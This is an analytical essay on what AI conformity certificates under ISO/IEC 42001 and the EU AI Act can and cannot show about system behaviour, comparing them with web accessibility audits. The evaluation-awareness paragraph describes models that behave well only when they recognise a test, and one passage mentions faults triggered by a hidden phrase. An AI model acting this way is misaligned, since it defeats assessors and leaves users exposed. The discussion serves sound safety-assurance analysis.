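# Can conformance certification verify that an AI system behaves safely?

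## What a certificate claims and what a behavioural safety property is

In conformance certification, an independent assessor checks a product, an organisation or a person against written requirements and formally states that it meets them. Buyers and regulators rely on these statements when they cannot repeat the checks themselves. The practice is now spreading to artificial intelligence. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU's version, which requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to put them through an assessment before selling them. Only some kinds of system need an outside assessor.

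Web accessibility has a longer record with checklists of this sort. A website can pass an audit against the standard checklist while blind people still struggle to use it. Power, Freire and colleagues (2012), in *Guidelines are Only Half of the Story*, audited a law office's home page and found no violations, yet blind users who attempted tasks on the site ran into 51 problems, six of them in the most severe class, "catastrophic". Some of these problems may have been on pages the audit didn't cover. An AI safety certificate might mislead in the same way, because a system could meet every requirement in a safety standard and still harm the people who use it.

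The checklist is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), developed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). Version 2.2 became an international standard in 2025, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025), and W3C is drafting a successor with more and finer requirements. The current version has 86 testable requirements, called success criteria, according to arc42's *WCAG 2.2*. One, for example, requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Each criterion belongs to one of three levels. Level A covers the most basic requirements, AA adds those that address the biggest and most common barriers, and AAA is the strictest. DfE, the UK's Department for Education, uses AA as its minimum. To conform at a level, a whole page must meet every criterion at that level and below. But a criterion that applies to nothing on the page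 counts as satisfied, so a site without video passes the video criteria, according to DfE's *Determine conformance*. The levels do not rank criteria by harm alone. In a passage that Wolberger quotes on a W3C mailing list, W3C explains that its working group considered both whether a criterion was essential to access and whether every kind of site could meet it. ISO (2025) acknowledges in its abstract of the standard that the guidelines cannot address the needs of people with every type, degree and combination of disability.

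### From specification to surveillance

The general vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The thing assessed may be a product, a process, a design, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation. A specified requirement is a "need or expectation that is stated", so the assessment does not cover unstated needs, however serious. ISO does not define "conformity" itself. Conformance, the term web developers use, is the state of meeting the requirements of a stated specification.

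An attestation that a product meets the requirements is called a declaration when the product's provider makes it, and certification when a third party does. A third party is a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A hired consultant who works on the provider's behalf and under its control counts as the provider, so a safety test by a contractor whom an AI developer controls is not third-party work. Accreditation is a third party's formal statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. It gives no direct information about any AI system.

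A hypothetical bank wants a certificate that its customer-service chatbot does not reveal one customer's account details to another. Someone must first write a specification that settles what counts as "account details", what counts as revealing them, and which version of the chatbot is covered. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to certification schemes, lists the stages that follow as selection and determination, then review, decision and attestation, then surveillance.

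Selection means choosing what to examine, such as this version of the chatbot, these 5,000 trial conversations and these release records. Determination means finding out the facts by testing the chatbot under a fixed procedure, inspecting it with professional judgement or auditing the bank's records. Even if the tests find no leak, a reviewer then asks whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient. It was not if all 5,000 conversations were in English and a third of the bank's customers write in Spanish. Somebody decides whether the evidence demonstrates that the chatbot meets the requirement only after that review. The certificate is the public statement of that decision, and its scope is limited to certain products or characteristics. Surveillance repeats some of the checks so that the certificate stays valid, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. If the supplier changes the chatbot's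 underlying model every few weeks, a certificate without surveillance may describe a version that is no longer in use.

ISO warns that the statement conveys assurance but gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. ISO also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim is true, and ISO ties it to events that have already occurred or results already obtained. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use, including a future one. An assessor can verify that the chatbot leaked nothing in 5,000 trial conversations, but can only validate the claim that it will leak nothing next year. A safety certificate is useful to the bank mostly for what it implies about next year.

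### Requirements on processes, documents and behaviour

A requirement in an AI standard may concern how an organisation works, what its documents contain or what its product does. For example, a process requirement could be that the bank's supplier must test every new version of the chatbot before release and record who approved it. A document requirement might call for a technical file that describes the training data, the intended use and the known limitations. A requirement on measured behaviour might be that the chatbot reveals account details to the wrong person no more than once in 10,000 randomly chosen customer conversations.

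The three requirements call for different work from the assessor, who interviews staff and reads records for the process requirement, reads the technical file for the document requirement, and has to run the chatbot for the behavioural requirement. They also support different conclusions. A supplier can meet the process requirement by testing every release, even if the test misses the leak. It can meet the document requirement by accurately describing the leak in the technical file under "known limitations". Only the behavioural requirement concerns whether the chatbot leaks, and then only under the conditions of the measurement. Jacobs and colleagues report that the EU's procedure for outside assessment consists of assessing the provider's quality management system (its procedures for keeping quality under control) and its technical documentation. The procedure therefore relies on process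 and document requirements.

There is a serious argument for relying on processes. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (CEN and CENELEC, 2024), a technical report from two European standards bodies, describes how this argument prevailed in medical devices. Assessors there came to expect software makers to submit their whole quality system for assessment. They reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so the only way to ensure safety was to check that the maker used state-of-the-art processes to develop the software and monitor it after sale. CEN and CENELEC know of no maker of software devices that now chooses a route based on checking the product instead.

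Tests cannot cover every input, and this is even more true of a chatbot than of the software in an infusion pump. Exhaustive testing therefore cannot prove safety, but a modest number of well-chosen tests can still show that a failure is rare or that it is common. A process audit supports a claim about behaviour only if good processes reliably lead to good behaviour. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a behaviour to a line of code and to the person who reviewed it. A language model's behaviour emerges from training on a large amount of text, and its developers can follow every procedure and still be surprised by the result. Process evidence is therefore a reasonable supplement to behavioural evidence, particularly for what happens after release, but a weak substitute for it.

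### Three forms of behavioural claim

A behavioural safety property is a statement of what a system does or does not do over a specified range of inputs and conditions. "The chatbot is safe" is not one, because it specifies no behaviour or range. Properties precise enough to test come in three logical forms, and the evidence needed to establish or refute a property depends heavily on its form.

The strictest form of behavioural safety property is that the system never does X for any input in a given range. One counterexample refutes it. Passing tests can establish it only if they cover every input in the range, and ranges of text are too large for that. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible twenty-word sequences. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so one harmless reply to a message does not guarantee that the next reply to the same message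 will be harmless.

That leaves two routes. One is a mathematical proof that covers the whole range, which requires a mathematical definition of X. Such a definition exists for "writes a file outside this folder" but not for "gives harmful advice". The other is to make X impossible by design. If the chatbot has no connection to the account database, and never receives account details by any other path, it cannot look up a customer's balance, and an inspector can confirm this without testing any conversations. The claim holds as long as nobody adds a connection.

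A weaker form is "does X in fewer than 1 in N uses". It claims that P(X) < 1/N for uses drawn from a stated population. Testing it requires a definition of a use (one message, one conversation, one customer's year) and a sample of trials that resembles the population. A single failure does not refute the claim, but a cluster of failures makes a low rate implausible, and a long run of trials without failure makes a high rate implausible. The number of trials needed grows with N. This form suits ordinary use by customers. It is poorly suited to deliberate attack, because an attacker who finds one message that works can send it a thousand times, however rare it was in last year's traffic. A low rate can still mean many failures. At five million conversations a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 allows almost 500 failures daily.

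A conditional property has the form "does X only under condition C". For example, the chatbot might reveal account details only after the customer has logged in. This is a "never" claim limited to cases where C is absent. One leak to somebody who has not logged in refutes it, and passing tests do not prove it, for the reasons above. How hard it is to support depends on what enforces the condition. If separate login software blocks the database until the customer has entered a password, an inspector can examine that software. If the chatbot has to judge the condition itself, as with "discusses lethal doses only with doctors", the assessor has much less to examine. Testers can run pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user is a doctor, but the chatbot sees only what the user types, and anyone can claim to be a doctor.

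The conditional form also guarantees less than it may seem to. A chatbot that reveals nothing to anybody satisfies it, just as the site without video satisfies the video criteria. A dangerous fault can also be conditional. If a system misbehaves only when a particular phrase appears in its input, testers who never type that phrase won't see the fault.

A certificate can state one of these forms of claim when the evidence supports only a weaker one. A requirement may read "the system does not reveal personal data", which is a "never" claim, while the evidence is a few thousand trials in which it revealed none, which supports only a claim about a rate.

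### From a certificate to less harm

Even a true certificate for a well-chosen property does little to reduce harm if coverage, efficacy, detection or transfer is low. Coverage is the share of real harms that some requirement in the specification addresses. If the bank's standard covers leaks but not bad financial advice, it leaves out the losses that such advice causes. Efficacy is how far meeting a requirement prevents the harm it addresses. A warning label on every answer, for example, may satisfy a rule about misleading advice without changing anyone's mind. Detection is the share of real defects that the assessor finds. Transfer is how far behaviour seen in a test carries over to actual use.

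Some invented figures show how the links combine. Suppose that without certification a type of AI system would cause 1,000 harms a year. With coverage of 60%, some requirement addresses 600 of them. With efficacy of 80%, full compliance would prevent 480. If assessors find 70% of the defects and the providers repair what the assessors find, the number falls to 336, and if 80% of the repairs hold up outside the test, to about 269:

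0.60 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 0.27

Certification would then prevent about 27% of the harms, even though every step is at least 60% effective. If the assessor found every defect, that figure would rise only to about 38%. Better assessment, repair or testing could not raise it above 60%, because the requirements cover only 60% of the harms. The calculation also assumes that providers would have repaired nothing without certification and that they repair nothing before the assessor arrives. If the prospect of an audit leads a provider to fix defects early, certification prevents more harm than the assessor's list of defects would suggest.

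Multiplying the averages assumes that the links are independent, so that defects assessors tend to miss are as likely as others to have repairs that would work, or would last. If the links are not independent, the same averages can produce very different results. Suppose that, of the 600 harms the requirements cover, efficacy holds for 480, detection for 420 and transfer for 480. If the failures overlap as much as possible, certification prevents 420 harms, or 42% of the original thousand. If they don't overlap at all, it prevents 180, or 18%.

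For AI systems, evaluation awareness is a particular reason to expect dependence between the links. Some models can recognise that they are probably being tested. If such a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, that one cause makes the assessor miss the defect and prevents the good test result from carrying over into use. Multiplying a general detection rate by a general transfer rate will therefore give a wrong estimate for these defects. It is safer to measure each link only on the cases that passed the previous one: efficacy among the harms that the requirements cover, detection among the defects whose repair would help, and transfer among the repairs that assessors prompted. These figures can be multiplied without assuming independence, but they are much harder to collect.

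## Reading an AI certificate: what was assessed, against what, and by whom

AI certificates tend to look alike, with a seal, the number of a standard and a date, but some cover a chatbot and others only the company that sells it. A buyer can tell them apart by asking five questions.

1. What did the assessor examine? It may have been an organisation, a model (the trained network that produces the text) or a deployed system (the model together with its instructions, filters and connections to other software). A good result for the model does not settle the matter for the system, which may connect the model to an account database.
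2. Against which requirements? The buyer needs the name of the standard, the edition, and the sites, products or clauses that the scope leaves out.
3. On what evidence? An assessor may have read records, studied a technical file or run the system. If somebody ran it, the buyer needs to know which version and how many trials.
4. Who did the assessing? It may have been the provider or a third party. A third party may be accredited, but for a different kind of assessment.
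5. When does the result lapse? A certificate normally has an expiry date, but a change to the system can make it out of date much sooner.

The certificate usually lists what was assessed, the standard and the date. The evidence is more often in an assessment report, which the buyer has to request.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management system standard, which means its requirements concern how an organisation runs its AI work. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their likely effects on people, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, or specific measures, on matters such as data quality. The organisation decides which controls apply to it and records its reasons in a "statement of applicability", so two companies can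 hold the same certificate with different controls in place.

The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may leak data or give harmful advice. Suppose the bank's supplier requires its staff to test 200 conversations before each release. The auditor checks the records of recent releases, finds the tests and signatures, and is satisfied. But a test of 200 conversations has only about a 2% chance of revealing a leak that occurs once in 10,000. A good auditor may ask why the supplier chose 200, but the standard gives no number to hold the supplier to.

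Certification companies, rather than ISO, issue certificates, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to these companies. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's government standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists it as requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements, including on what auditors must know, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. A chatbot vendor cannot be certified to ISO/IEC 42006, so a brochure claiming otherwise is a bad sign.

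The general standard also limits how much the bank can rely on the certifier's accreditation. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, point out that ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals only with management systems. In their view, an assessor with this accreditation alone is not competent to assess technical systems.

A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. The auditors reassess the organisation, so the certificate can stay valid even if the supplier replaces the model the chatbot runs on.

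### Who assesses what under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires conformity assessment only for high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, hiring and law enforcement. The second is AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. A system with a listed use can still not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The bank's customer-service chatbot would normally be in neither group, so the Act would not require a conformity assessment, but a system that scores loan applicants would be on the Annex III list.

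Article 43 of the Act assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system. In the table below, a notified body is an assessor that an EU member state has designated to work under EU product law. A harmonised standard is a standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | Annex VI, internal control | The provider |
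| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometrics | Annex VII, quality system and technical documentation | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | The procedure in the product's own law, plus parts of Annex VII | Usually a notified body |

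There are exceptions for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities use. The table excludes cars and aircraft because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws.

Under Annex VI, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical file with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration and, without any third-party certification, applies the CE mark, by which a maker declares that a product meets EU law. Systems that rank job applicants or help the police evaluate evidence take this route. As Jacobs and colleagues note, the provider has to assess its quality system only once, because Annex VI, unlike Annex VII, does not require repeated audits. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters CE, so a buyer can tell from the mark which route the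 provider took.

Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality system and the technical file, and can have access to the data the provider used for training and testing. It may ask for more evidence or more tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters only after it has tried all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity and found them insufficient. After certification, it audits the quality system periodically and may test the AI system again.

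A notified body can issue an Annex VII certificate without running the system if it finds the provider's test results sufficient. That may be reasonable when the results are detailed and the body can check how the provider obtained them. But a buyer who reads "assessed by a notified body" should ask who ran the tests. The certificate lasts at most four years for listed uses and five for AI in regulated products, and a substantial modification of the system requires a new assessment.

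None of these procedures is compulsory yet, so a provider that shows an assessment under the Act has chosen to undergo it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The Act is also expected to take full effect in 2028 according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

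The Omnibus also changed who is in charge of some assessments. The adopted text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes the EU's AI Office responsible for the outside assessment of certain systems, such as biometric ones, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, though the provider still pays them directly.

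### AI inside regulated products

For regulated products, the Act uses procedures that legislators designed for boats, lifts and pressure vessels. Most come from a common EU set of eight "modules", lettered A to H. A manufacturer can often choose among them, and the choice determines what the assessor examines.

Two identical motorboats, each with an AI system that steers it away from collisions, could reach the market after quite different examinations. For some classes of boat, the maker can choose Modules B and C together, in which an outside body examines the design and the maker's own controls ensure that each boat matches it. The maker can instead choose Module H, in which an outside body approves and audits the maker's quality system.

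Jacobs and colleagues mapped these options across the product laws and found that several, including Modules B, C, F and G, require no audit of the quality system. The original Act added some checks of the AI system's technical documentation, but no audit of the organisation behind it. They regard this as a serious gap. They argue that a one-time assessment of the product is inconclusive if the system continues to learn after sale or if nobody can predict its behaviour from its inner workings. In their view, the company's response to changes in behaviour is then what matters, and an assessor can only see that over time. They base this on legal analysis and known properties of AI systems, and did not count defects that these procedures missed.

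The Commission's proposal for the Omnibus would have required the missing audit, but it would also have deleted the clause that applied Annex VII's technical checks to regulated products. Jacobs and colleagues saw that a manufacturer using Module H could then have had its organisation assessed without anyone having to test or inspect the AI system.

The legislators did not adopt that version. The final Article 43(3) requires an assessment of the quality system and also applies the points of Annex VII on data access, testing and access to the model, as well as the periodic audits. On paper, the assessment now has to cover both the organisation and the system. The article by Jacobs and colleagues appeared on 17 July 2026 but discusses only the proposal, so its criticism of the Omnibus does not carry over to the law now in force.

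Jacobs and colleagues also found a gap that is harder to close, because it concerns which products count as high-risk at all. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product's own law requires a third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices need none, even when they belong to a high-risk device class, so the Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to the AI in them. One example is custom-made software that informs diagnosis or treatment where a wrong decision could kill the patient. Jacobs and colleagues think the legislators probably did not intend this. The Omnibus keeps the link to third-party assessment but narrows it, so that an assessment required only for reasons such as radio interference no longer counts.

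The requirements may also come to differ between products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where manufacturers may follow only part of the Act because another product law protects people at least as well. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI before they hold a designation under the Act, if the authorities have checked them against certain rules in the Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for that designation. A buyer of an AI medical device in 2027 could therefore ask whether the notified body's designation covers AI or only medical devices.

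Jacobs and colleagues point out that neither the CE mark nor a certificate protects a provider from product liability. A court can still find a properly assessed product defective.

### EN 18286 and the standards still missing

The Act states many requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these terms into criteria an assessor can check. Under Article 40, a provider that follows such a standard gains a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. This helps the provider in a dispute with a regulator but does not affect how often the system fails.

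The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, but only the one on quality management, EN 18286:2026, has been cited in the Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the implementing decision in the Official Journal. On 23 July, almost three months before the citation, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a promotional announcement by the British standards body, already described the standard as providing a presumption of conformity.

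The presumption of conformity now exists, but it is narrow. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Other articles cover accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Every harmonised standard for the Act has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, where a buyer can check what a claim of conformity covers.

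The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses "quality" in an unusual sense, which can be understood as compliance with everything the EU AI Act requires of providers. Its clauses on verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents are all process requirements.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not substitute for EN 18286. The Commission requested a new standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires. A company that has one system in place can still reuse much of the work for the other, and the draft of EN 18286 includes a table of correspondence between the two. In slides for makers of regulated products, BSI (2026) divides an assessment under the Act into the quality system, the technical documentation, and the verification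 of AI models and datasets. A certificate to EN 18286 helps only with the quality system.

Among the unfinished standards, the one on risk management will probably matter most for behaviour, because it governs how a provider decides that a system is safe enough to sell. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. It includes a chapter on testing, with a test plan and tests in real-world conditions. But it "does not specify acceptable risk levels" and instead requires the provider to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk.

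Suppose that one chatbot supplier accepts one leak in 1,000 conversations and another accepts one in a million. If each can justify its figure and meets it, both could conform to the same standard. This is reasonable because the standard has to cover hiring software as well as medical devices, and no single figure would suit both. The web guidelines could fix a contrast ratio because text on a screen is much the same everywhere. But a certificate of conformity to this standard would mean little to a buyer without the provider's own criteria. The draft may still change, as public comment in Germany closed only on 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards institute.

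The standards on accuracy and robustness are further behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy project, and DIN lists the same date for robustness. EN 18286 took about a year to go from public draft to citation. At that pace, a draft on accuracy would have to be out by about now, four months after the project began, for the standard to be in place when the duties for listed uses start in December 2027. The drafters may have older text to build on, because DIN still lists another part of the same series under the title "Accuracy and robustness". That part's abstract describes a standard on transparency, though, so the draft scheduled for January 2027 should not be mistaken for the one on accuracy. In July 2026 Portail Qualité also listed the standards on cybersecurity, bias, datasets, logging, transparency and human oversight as under development.

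The delay affects who assesses a system. A biometrics provider cannot choose self-assessment by following EN 18286 alone, because that option depends on standards for the requirements on the system itself. If those standards are still missing in December 2027 and the Commission has not issued its own specifications, every such provider will need a notified body. Once the standards are complete, a provider that follows them all can assess itself, so progress on standards may reduce outside assessment.

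The pressure to finish has also changed how the standards are made. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the public enquiry, the standards bodies can skip the final vote and leave the comments for the next version. An edition can then go into use with known objections unanswered, so it is worth checking the year after a standard's number, which identifies the edition. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission to make the drafting of these standards more transparent.

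### A chatbot vendor shows an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

Suppose that the bank is choosing a chatbot, and a vendor sends it an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The scope reads "development and operation of conversational AI services". The certificate carries the marks of a certifier and an accreditation body, and it expires in two years. If it is genuine, the bank may conclude the following:

- An outside certifier judged that the vendor's management of its AI work met the standard at the time of the audit.
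- The vendor has procedures for assessing the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and somebody is responsible for them.
- The auditor saw records showing that staff used these procedures, at least in the cases that the auditor sampled.
- An accreditation body has found the certifier competent to audit management systems.
- The certifier should return each year and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

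It may not conclude any of these things:

- The chatbot leaks account details less often than some stated rate.
- Anybody outside the vendor has tested the chatbot.
- The auditor looked at the records for this particular chatbot. The vendor may have several, and auditors work from samples.
- The model underneath has been assessed. Vendors often license it from another company, which the certificate does not cover.
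- The risks that the vendor accepted are ones that the bank would accept.
- The vendor meets the quality management requirements of the AI Act.

The certificate may still be some evidence about behaviour, if vendors with well-behaved chatbots are more likely to hold one. How much depends on the size of that difference. Suppose that 20% of the chatbots on the market leak more than the bank can tolerate, and that 60% of the vendors with acceptable chatbots hold the certificate. If 50% of the vendors with leaky chatbots hold it too, the chance that a certified vendor's chatbot is leaky is

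(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.17

The certificate has then lowered the bank's estimate from 20% to 17%. If only 20% of the vendors with leaky chatbots hold it, the estimate falls to about 8%, a useful reduction. All these figures are invented, and the bank cannot learn from the text of the standard which case is closer to the truth. To find out, somebody would have to compare the chatbots of certified and uncertified vendors.

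The bank can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate. The statement of applicability shows which controls the vendor left out and why. The vendor's impact assessment for this chatbot, if it exists, shows whether anybody considered leaks between customers. The most useful document would be the test report for the latest release, with the version, the number of conversations tested, the languages, the definition of a leak and the number of leaks found. A vendor with a working management system should have these documents, so failure to produce a test report for the product it is selling would reveal a gap that the certificate did not show.

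## Do the requirements cover the harm? Evidence from web accessibility

Suppose the vendor's test report shows that the bank's chatbot leaked nothing. The bank still can't learn from the report or the standard whether leaks are what harms its customers most. To find out, someone has to observe the people the standard should protect and compare the problems they encounter against its requirements. Researchers have done this several times for the web accessibility guidelines, and each time the requirements did not cover a large share of the problems.

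### How to sort problems against requirements

*Disabled people and the Web* (Freire, 2012) describes the method in detail, using the sessions behind the study by Power and colleagues. The method starts with affected people doing ordinary tasks. In these sessions, 32 blind people used screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, to do things like book concert tickets or look up council tax. About ten of them tried each of 16 websites. They thought aloud as they worked, and when something went wrong they paused and rated it on a four-point scale from "cosmetic" to "catastrophic". The researchers also logged problems that the users did not mention, which made up 17% of the 1,383 recorded.

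The researchers then looked for a success criterion that clearly addressed each problem. A criterion that merely touched on the subject did not count. Nor did one with an exception for the case in hand. WCAG 2.0 limits background noise in recordings, for example, but exempts audio captchas, the spoken puzzles that keep out bots. A user who could not make out a noisy captcha therefore had a problem that no criterion covered. If a criterion did apply, the researchers went back to an archived copy of the page and checked the link, image or form where the user had got stuck. Each problem ended up in one of three groups:

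- **Not covered.** No requirement addresses the problem, so only a new requirement could help.
- **Covered but not met.** The site broke a requirement that addresses the problem. Better enforcement might have prevented it.
- **Covered and met.** The site did what the requirement asks, and the user had the problem anyway. The requirement itself needs work.

In the terms used earlier, the problems that no requirement covers are a failure of coverage, and those that persist on a site that met the requirement that covers them are a failure of efficacy.

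Sorting the problems takes judgement, and the rules for doubtful cases affect the result. Counting loosely related criteria would have raised coverage. When an audit was open to interpretation, as with a museum link labelled only "Explore", the researchers recorded the criterion as not met. This reduced the number of problems that persisted even though a criterion was met. Three specialists agreed on rules for the most frequent categories, which contained about 40% of the problems, but one researcher coded most of the video.

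The problems a study finds also depend on who takes part. Besides blind users, Freire observed 19 partially sighted and 13 dyslexic people on the same sites. The 64 participants ran into 1,513 distinct problems, about 83% of which affected only one of the three groups. A study with blind users alone would have missed half of the distinct problems.

### The Disability Rights Commission's study

The method's best-known early use was much larger. City University London tested sites against WCAG 1.0, which has 65 "checkpoints" instead of success criteria, for *The Web* (2004), a formal investigation by the Disability Rights Commission, a British public body. In automated tests of 1,000 sites' home pages, 81% failed at least one checkpoint at the most basic level. Fifty people with visual, hearing or physical impairments or dyslexia then attempted 913 tasks on 100 of the sites, mostly at home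 with their own equipment. They succeeded in 76% of the tasks whose outcome they were confident about, and the figure for blind participants was 53%.

The users and the experts working with them identified 585 problems. Of these, 45% involved no breach of any checkpoint, so they could have occurred on a site that conformed at the highest level. Five checkpoints from the higher levels accounted for another 34% of all the problems, so at least 79% could have occurred on a site that met only the basic level, Level A. Someone who relies on an accessibility certificate therefore needs to know the level as well as the standard.

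The 45% figure is only an approximate measure of coverage. The Disability Rights Commission separated problems that involved a breach from those that did not, but a problem may involve no breach either because no checkpoint addresses it or because the site met the checkpoint that does.

The Commission also ran a small controlled comparison in which blind people and a matched group of non-disabled people used three sites with high accessibility ratings and three with low ones. Both groups completed nearly all their tasks on the high-rated sites. On the low-rated sites, the non-disabled group completed every task, but the blind group completed 67%. Blind users took 114 seconds per task on the high-rated sites and 173 on the low-rated ones.

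This is evidence that accessible design helps, but it is weaker evidence for the checklist, because the better sites may have been better in other ways. Non-disabled users were also faster on them, taking 36 seconds rather than 52. On both kinds of site, blind users took a little over three times as long as non-disabled users. The difference in completed tasks is harder to explain by good design in general, since only the blind users failed tasks on the worse sites, though six sites is a small sample.

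### W3C's reply

W3C (2004) responded the day the report appeared, arguing that its guidelines addressed 95% of the barriers that the disabled users had reported. It said that its web content guidelines covered 77% and its separate guidelines for browsers and media players covered another 18%. It argued that the Commission had neglected the role of browsers and assistive technology in making a site usable.

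W3C used only the Commission's table of frequent problems, whose counts add up to 425 of the 585 problems. If W3C's percentages refer to those counts, the web guidelines covered about 327 problems. That is 56% of all 585 even if the guidelines covered none of the rarer ones, close to the Commission's figure of 55%. If so, much of the apparent conflict between 55% and 95% comes from W3C leaving out the rarer problems and adding the browser guidelines.

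The point about browsers is fair when the question is who should fix a problem. Blind users' most frequent problem was incompatibility between a page and their screen reader, which a website's owner cannot always fix. But a website's certificate does not cover the visitor's browser. The buyer of a website therefore needs the figure for the web guidelines alone, while a policymaker who can also set rules for browsers may care more about the combined figure. An AI system raises a similar question when the harm depends partly on software that someone else supplies.

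### How many problems would remain on a conformant site

W3C published WCAG 2.0 in 2008. *Validating WCAG versions 1.0 and 2.0 through usability testing with disabled users* (Rømen and Svanæs, 2012) found that it covered hardly more accessibility problems than WCAG 1.0. Rømen and Svanæs tested two websites with seven disabled people and a control group of six others. WCAG 1.0 could have identified 27% of the accessibility problems, a result they had first published in 2008, and WCAG 2.0 about 32%. Allowing for the small number of participants, they arrived at 42% and 49%, respectively, with 95% confidence.

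Both sites belonged to Norwegian municipalities, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Freire recounts that six of the problems in the study were critical, meaning that they kept the user from completing the task, and only two of these had a matching criterion at Level A of WCAG 2.0. A plain count gives a minor annoyance the same weight as a complete barrier, so anyone who uses the method should repeat the sorting for the most severe problems alone.

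Power and colleagues found somewhat higher coverage for blind users, with WCAG 2.0 covering 50.4% of their 1,383 problems. The table also includes Freire's results for the other two groups.

| Users | Problems | Not covered | Covered but not met | Covered and met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 1,383 | 49.6% | 42.0% | 8.4% |
| Partially sighted | 936 | 65.7% | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Dyslexic | 693 | 83.8% | 12.7% | 3.5% |

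Suppose that every site in the study had met every criterion. The uncovered problems would still be there, and so would those that occurred although the site had met the criterion. For blind users that makes

49.6% + 8.4% = 58.0%

of the problems observed. The same sum gives 79% for partially sighted users and 87% for dyslexic users. These are minimum figures, because nobody knows how many of the problems in the middle column would have gone away if the sites had met the criteria.

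The 58% figure fits Level A best, because the researchers counted a problem as "covered and met" if the site had met one relevant criterion, even if it failed a stricter one on the same subject. WCAG 2.0 has several such pairs. Level A requires a video to have either a spoken description of what happens on screen or a full text alternative, while AA requires the spoken description. In 16 cases, blind users rejected a text alternative that was good enough for Level A. In another 41 cases, a link's destination was clear only from the surrounding text. That satisfies Level A, but many blind users go through a page's links as a separate list, without the surrounding text. AAA requires the link to make sense by itself. If the stricter criteria had solved all these cases, the 58% would fall to about 57% for sites at AA and 54% at AAA.

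### Requirements that sites met without helping

The problems that persisted on pages meeting the relevant criterion show how a requirement can fail. On one site, blind users were looking for a date in a difficult legal text. The site offered a simplified summary, as WCAG 2.0 recommends, but it left out the date. The test for this technique checks only whether the summary is easy to read. In 12 other cases, users struggled with data tables that had all the recommended markup. Moving around a table with a screen reader takes skill, and the markup did little to help people who had not learned how.

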